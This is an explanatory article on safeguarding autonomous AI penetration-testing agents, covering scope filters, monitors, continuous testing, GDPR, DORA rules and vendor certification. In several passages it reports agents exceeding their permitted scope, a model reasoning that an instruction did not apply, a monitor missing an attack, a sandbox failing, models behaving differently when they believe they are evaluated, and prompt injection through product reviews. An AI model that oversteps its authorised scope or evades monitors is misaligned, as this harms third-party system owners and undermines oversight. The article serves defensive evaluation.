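A language model receives its instructions as text, along with web pages, error messages and its own notes, and all of these affect what it does next. An instruction not to attack the payment firm makes an attack less likely, but the model may misread the instruction, lose it during a long run, or reason that it doesn't apply. Claude reasoned in a similar way when it argued that a real company must be part of Anthropic's exercise.

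Text on the target can also change what the agent does. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. Anyone who can post a product review on Larkfield's website could try this. Hanstock writes, "A human pen-tester cannot be reprogrammed by reading a webpage." According to the article on Pentera's product, OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models and knows of no reliable way to prevent it.

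A network filter compares an address with a list, so neither the review nor the model's argument, however persuasive, affects the result. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* likewise recommends that enforcement for AI agents in general belong in "the harness and the network, not the prompt". The harness is the software around the model that carries out its commands. Cloudflare also recommends giving agents passwords that expire when the task ends, which limits the harm if a model leaks one.

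Some limits are hard to express as a list of addresses. Larkfield's agent may need to log in through an outside company's page without attacking it, but logging in and attacking both send traffic to the same address. Shah, in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*, describes this as a soft boundary. The agent can reach the login page but has instructions not to attack it. Such an instruction is weaker than a block, and the system it covers probably belongs to someone else.

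XBOW has a second model examine each proposed action before it runs. This model is shown the action but not the agent's reasons for it. Anthropic's tests support this design, since the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 attack was the one that read the model's reasoning. XBOW also says the second model can't be convinced or bypassed, but offers no test results for that claim. Such a model can misjudge an action, so it is better used alongside a fixed filter than in place of one.

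Blocks can fail too, as OpenAI's sandbox did. A filter will also let an attack through if someone mistakenly adds, say, a dental surgery's address to the list of permitted targets. Shah considers configuration mistakes more likely than malicious behaviour, and Aikido's product warns customers before a test if a target looks like a production system. Instructions are still a useful second safeguard because they may stop an agent from trying something the filter wrongly allows.

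### Tests that never end

A scope agreed for one Sunday can be out of date by the next. Suppose Larkfield gives up a rented server and the hosting company assigns its address to another customer. An agent that tests the shop every night from the old list will attack that customer's server, and the filter will allow it because the address is still on the list.

Some firms include new machines automatically. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* puts all assets in scope by default, except those the customer lists as exclusions, so a new machine gets tested even if nobody remembers to list it. The rules also ban brute-force password guessing, denial-of-service attacks and untested tools. Putting all assets in scope is reasonable for an office network where the customer owns nearly everything, but much riskier on the public internet, where a new address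 under Larkfield's name may lead to a delivery company's server.

Praetorian asks clients to answer approval requests within two business days. An agent that can finish a test in an afternoon may therefore spend longer waiting for permission than testing. A customer can shorten the wait by approving some kinds of action in advance, but then nobody reviews each of those actions before the agent takes it. XBOW suggests that the rules specify which repairs the agent may retest by itself and when a newly found attack path needs fresh authorisation.

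OWASP requires testers to recheck the scope at intervals and to set rules for tests that start automatically after a software update. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves continuous testing out of the first version of its standard. A vendor can still use the standard for a year-round service, but only by treating each test as a separate engagement with its own limits.

The tester can change as well as the target, and if the firm replaces the agent's language model, Larkfield won't have seen how the new tester behaves. Under the Cloud Security Alliance standard, a change to the model, the tools or the software that directs the attack invalidates earlier claims about the product until someone evaluates it again. A useful contract term would let Larkfield pause the service until it has approved such a change.

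The signed permission has to cover shared hosted systems that the agent could reach, even when nobody plans to attack them. This includes the software that manages several customers' servers. If the firm has no permission for that software, its controls must keep the agent away from it. The agent may still come across evidence of a flaw there, so the parties agree in advance how they will warn the system's owner. The final report must include the discovery, even if the details have to stay secret for a while.

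### When the agent reads customers' data

If Larkfield sells to people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to its customer records. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to test their security regularly where appropriate, which gives Larkfield a reason to run the test. But Larkfield remains responsible for the data while the test runs. The testing firm will usually be a "processor", meaning that it handles personal data on Larkfield's behalf, and it needs a written contract with specific terms.

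If the agent sends what it reads to an outside language model, the model's provider may become a processor too. The testing firm then needs Larkfield's written authorisation to use that provider, and sending the data outside Europe brings further conditions. The Cloud Security Alliance standard requires the firm to declare every destination for the target's data, with the country, the retention period and any masking.

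Names and addresses have to be masked before the text leaves the firm's computers. If software removes them only from the final report, the model's provider has already received them. Pentera says it sends only minimal, redacted data to its model, and that the data is not retained or used for training. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids sending this data to a provider, but must still protect its logs.

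The agent can often prove a flaw without reading any real customer's record. To find out whether one customer can see another's orders, the firm can create two test accounts and have the agent log in to the first and try to read the second's orders. XBOW's guidance also suggests simulating data theft, which the agent could do, for example, by copying an invented file to show that a thief could have taken the real ones.

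A test can still cause a personal data breach. An agent that reads one address within Larkfield's instructions probably hasn't caused one, but an agent that copies the whole customer table to an unapproved service may have. The firm would have to tell Larkfield without undue delay. Larkfield would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. This leaves little time to work out what the agent did, so the firm needs logs that identify each record the agent opened.

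### The live tests that European law requires

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has required selected large financial companies to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The test copies the methods of real attackers who might target the company, and it must take place on the live systems behind critical or important functions. The ECB can change how often the largest banks are tested (ECB, 2025).

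The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They generally cover systemically important banks, stock exchanges above a certain size, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. According to the preamble, a test could crash live systems or cause data to be lost or disclosed.

Supervisors take part in every phase. The company's board and the supervisor both approve the scope. A specialist in criminal and state hacking then proposes attacks, and the company chooses at least three. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to the supervisor's test managers. A small control team inside the company runs the test and can suspend it if it threatens important services. The company's defenders don't know about the test, so the supervisor can see how they respond to what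 looks like a real attack.

Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have expertise, an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage risk, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. Under the Commission's rules, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. Testers must use "scope and date kill switches", remove any malware they installed, and securely delete the passwords they captured.

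Some companies can use their own staff as testers but must hire outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outside testers, according to *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

An autonomous agent could not qualify as the tester by itself. It has no work history to list in a curriculum vitae, and the Commission's rules require a team of at least three people. The team also needs skills in deceiving staff and breaking into buildings, which most testing agents don't have. The exception for less qualified testers is meant for when a company can't find suitable ones, so a bank couldn't use it just because an agent was cheaper. The Cloud Security Alliance standard also forbids vendors from presenting a certified tool as equivalent to a full test of this kind.

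A qualified team could probably use an agent as one of its tools, since the Commission's rules do not prohibit automation. Secrecy would be an obstacle, because the company must limit knowledge of the test to the control team, the board, the testers, the threat specialist and the supervisor. An agent that used a model run by another company could send that company details of a bank's weaknesses. A model running on the testers' own computers would fit the rules more easily.

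There is also a good argument for using agents in these tests, because criminals now use them and a test without one may no longer resemble a real attack. A European Central Bank letter advising banks on AI threats recommends exercises with fast, high-volume attacks but, according to XBOW, doesn't explain how banks should test their defences at that speed. XBOW would benefit if banks bought such tests, but the gap seems real. The standards work of CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, includes requirements for AI in threat-led tests.

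### Who has checked the safeguards?

Nearly all the public evidence that these limits work comes from companies that sell them. XBOW says its agents attack live applications every day, but it doesn't say how often they try to leave the scope or how often they succeed. Shah reports that Aikido's filter once stopped an agent from following an application into production, which shows that the filter worked in that case and was needed. But a vendor can count only the attempts its filter caught, so an outsider would have to record the traffic separately to find any that got through.

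Aikido's head of AI testing has said that "five percent" of agents "aren't always sensible". Shah mentions 250 agents running at once, so about 12 of them would be unreliable at that rate. But the five percent figure sounds like a manner of speaking, and Aikido doesn't explain how it was measured.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a survey about AI agents of all kinds, 53% of organisations said their agents sometimes or occasionally exceeded their permissions, and only 8% said this never happened. Kelly (2026), in *AI Agent Scope Violations*, notes that Zenity, a company that sells AI security products, commissioned the survey. The 53% is a share of organisations, not tasks, and could include a company whose agents exceeded their permissions once in a million tasks. Larkfield therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely a single test is to go wrong.

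Vendors could produce much better evidence. If an agent never leaves its scope in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. A vendor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the agent leaves its scope in fewer than one test in 1,000. A company that attacks live systems every day may already have run that many. It could publish the total, the number of blocked attempts to leave scope and every known failure, and let an outsider check the records.

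Independent certification is only beginning. OWASP's standard, *APTS*, has 173 requirements but no certification body, and vendors may assess themselves. It was at version 0.1.0 in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance published its standard in November, and the standard's featured contributors all work for Terra Security, which sells automated testing. Nobody can issue certificates under that standard until its supporting documents are published. Even then, a certificate will cover the quality of the evidence a tool produces, and vendors will not be allowed to present it as proof that the tool is safe to use.

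In the planned evaluations, evaluators will compare how an agent behaves when it has been told that it is being evaluated and when it hasn't. If it stays in scope only when told, the vendor must disclose this and can't claim the highest grades. This check would help with a problem from the incidents of 2026, in which some models' actions depended partly on whether they thought their surroundings were real.

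CREST has moved faster, adding optional requirements in July 2026 for firms that use AI, with an independent assessment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the first ten firms have qualified. This accreditation is better evidence than a vendor's own description, but it concerns how responsibly a firm uses AI, and CREST has not published failure rates for the agents involved. CREST also found that testing firms use AI mostly for reconnaissance, analysis and reports, and still rely heavily on people for riskier stages.

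Buyers seem to have become more cautious too. Jha (2026), in *What to Evaluate Before You Let an AI Agent Exploit Your Systems*, cites an industry survey showing that the share of organisations willing to rely entirely on AI for testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Most now prefer to combine AI with human testers. Jha's article appeared three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the fall almost certainly began before buyers knew about it. Jha writes for Strobes, which sells AI testing with human approval, so it benefits from this preference.

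False alarms may explain some of the distrust. Jha reports that the security firm Doyensec found false-positive rates of 4% and 11% for two commercial AI platforms on the same application. Strobes claims no false positives among 31 comparable findings, but its own staff checked them. Even if an outsider had confirmed all 31, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, so the result doesn't show that Strobes is more accurate than the platform with the 4% rate. None of these figures measures whether an agent stays in scope.

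Larkfield's owner can check some of this before buying a test. The firm could point its agent at an excluded server that Larkfield controls, while Larkfield's staff watch for traffic. The owner could then press the emergency stop during a trial run and time how long the requests continue. A failed trial would be a good reason to keep the agent away from the live shop, though a successful one wouldn't prove that the agent is safe.
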